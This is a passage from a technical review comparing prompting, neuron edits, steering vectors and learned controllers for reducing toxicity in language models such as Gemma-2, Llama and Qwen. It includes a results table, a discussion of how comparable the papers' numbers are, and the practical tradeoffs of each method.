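FLAS, Jin and colleagues' method, did beat prompting. It trains a small network that takes the running state and a description of the concept as input, then changes the state in three steps, each depending on the result of the one before. On concepts absent from its training, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the 9-billion-parameter version, it scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091, a lead of only 0.022. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller model extends about 0.05 either side of its score, so if the larger model's interval is similar, that lead could easily be due to chance. FLAS also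 requires training on 16,000 concepts and adds 255 million parameters to the larger model.

For detoxification, the outcome depends heavily on the prompt. Duan and colleagues tested two prompt-based methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Self-Reminder, which adds a reminder to behave responsibly, lowered toxicity from 0.427 to 0.359. Self-Examination, in which the model checks its own output for harm, lowered it to 0.248, almost the same as GLOSS. In Wang and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7b-chat, a positive prompt raised toxicity slightly, from 0.181 to 0.191, which makes it a much weaker baseline than Self-Examination.

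The experiments described so far test neuron methods only against weak prompts. Suau and colleagues compared AURA, on an older model, with simple instructions to be kind or harmless. Lai and colleagues gave the edited and unedited models the same single prompt, so they measured what the edit adds to that prompt, not whether a better prompt would work as well. The AxBench results that Jin and colleagues list include no feed-forward neuron method.

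A fair test would use a recent instruction-tuned model and a prompt that gives several example rewrites, explicitly asks the model to keep every fact, and has it check its final answer. Unedited Qwen-2.5-7B cleaned up nearly all the toxic sentences in Kong and colleagues' test, so a harder task, such as rewriting formal text as informal, would be more informative.

### Comparisons within the same experiment

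The table below compares methods only where the same paper tested them on the same model. Each cell gives toxicity and then a measure of damage, which is MMLU accuracy in the first two rows (higher is better) and perplexity in the others (lower is better). The rows from Duan and colleagues use the Self-Examination prompt, and the row from Simai and colleagues uses the settings with a topicality of about 0.30.

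| Experiment | Unedited | Prompt | Neurons (AURA) | Plain steering vector | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Gemma-2 2B | 13.4% / 53.1 | – | 9.0% / 53.0 | 5.4% / 51.7 | 2.9% / 51.3 |
| *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Llama-3 8B | 15.0% / 65.3 | – | 8.1% / 65.5 | 6.7% / 64.3 | 4.4% / 64.5 |
| Duan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 / 9.7 | 0.248 / 9.7 | – | – | 0.245 / 11.2 |
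| Duan and colleagues, Gemma-2 9B | 0.424 / 15.8 | 0.276 / 15.9 | – | – | 0.228 / 17.4 |
| Simai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.163 / 3.4 | – | – | 0.047 / 5.0 | 0.037 / 4.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.181 / 13.7 | 0.191 / 60.0 | – | 0.162 / 34.1 | 0.061 / 13.0 |

No row includes both a prompt and a neuron method. All six rows concern open-ended text, so they provide no evidence about which method best preserves a sentence's meaning during rewriting.

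Numbers in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the papers use different models, prompts, toxicity scorers and steering strengths. Activation addition (ActAdd), a simple form of steering vector, appears in three of the papers. It reduced toxicity by 4% on Llama-3 8B as measured by the RoBERTa classifier, by 10% in Wang and colleagues' test, and by 53% in Simai and colleagues' test at a strength of 1. So a neuron method that removes 50% of toxicity in one paper isn't necessarily better than a direction that removes 30% in another.

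### Where neuron edits have an advantage

Neuron edits that multiply activations by constant factors add no computation once the factors are part of the weights. A prompt adds tokens to every request, and the encoder of Simai and colleagues and the network in FLAS have to run while the model writes. But GLOSS also edits the weights permanently, and an engineer could build the subspace removal of Singh and colleagues into the matrix that scores words. A fixed steering vector requires only one addition per layer. Saving computation is therefore a reason to prefer neuron edits to prompts and learned controllers, but hardly to directions.

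Damping, NAM-TST and CANS also have a numerical strength setting, as do steering vectors, but prompts do not. Building an edit into the weights fixes its strength, so a service that lets each user choose a level of formality would have to store several versions of the edited weights or apply the factors during generation.

A more distinctive advantage is that scaling a neuron has little effect when the neuron is barely active. This may be why AURA preserved MMLU accuracy better than the direction methods, though no experiment here isolates that cause. An edit also stays in place when a user writes hostile instructions, and AURA counteracted many of these.

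However, AURA reduced toxicity less than a steering vector did on both models in the one paper that compares them directly. Neuron edits also require access to the model's internals and a new selection of neurons for each model, whereas a prompt works on closed models and is quick to reword if the result is wrong.
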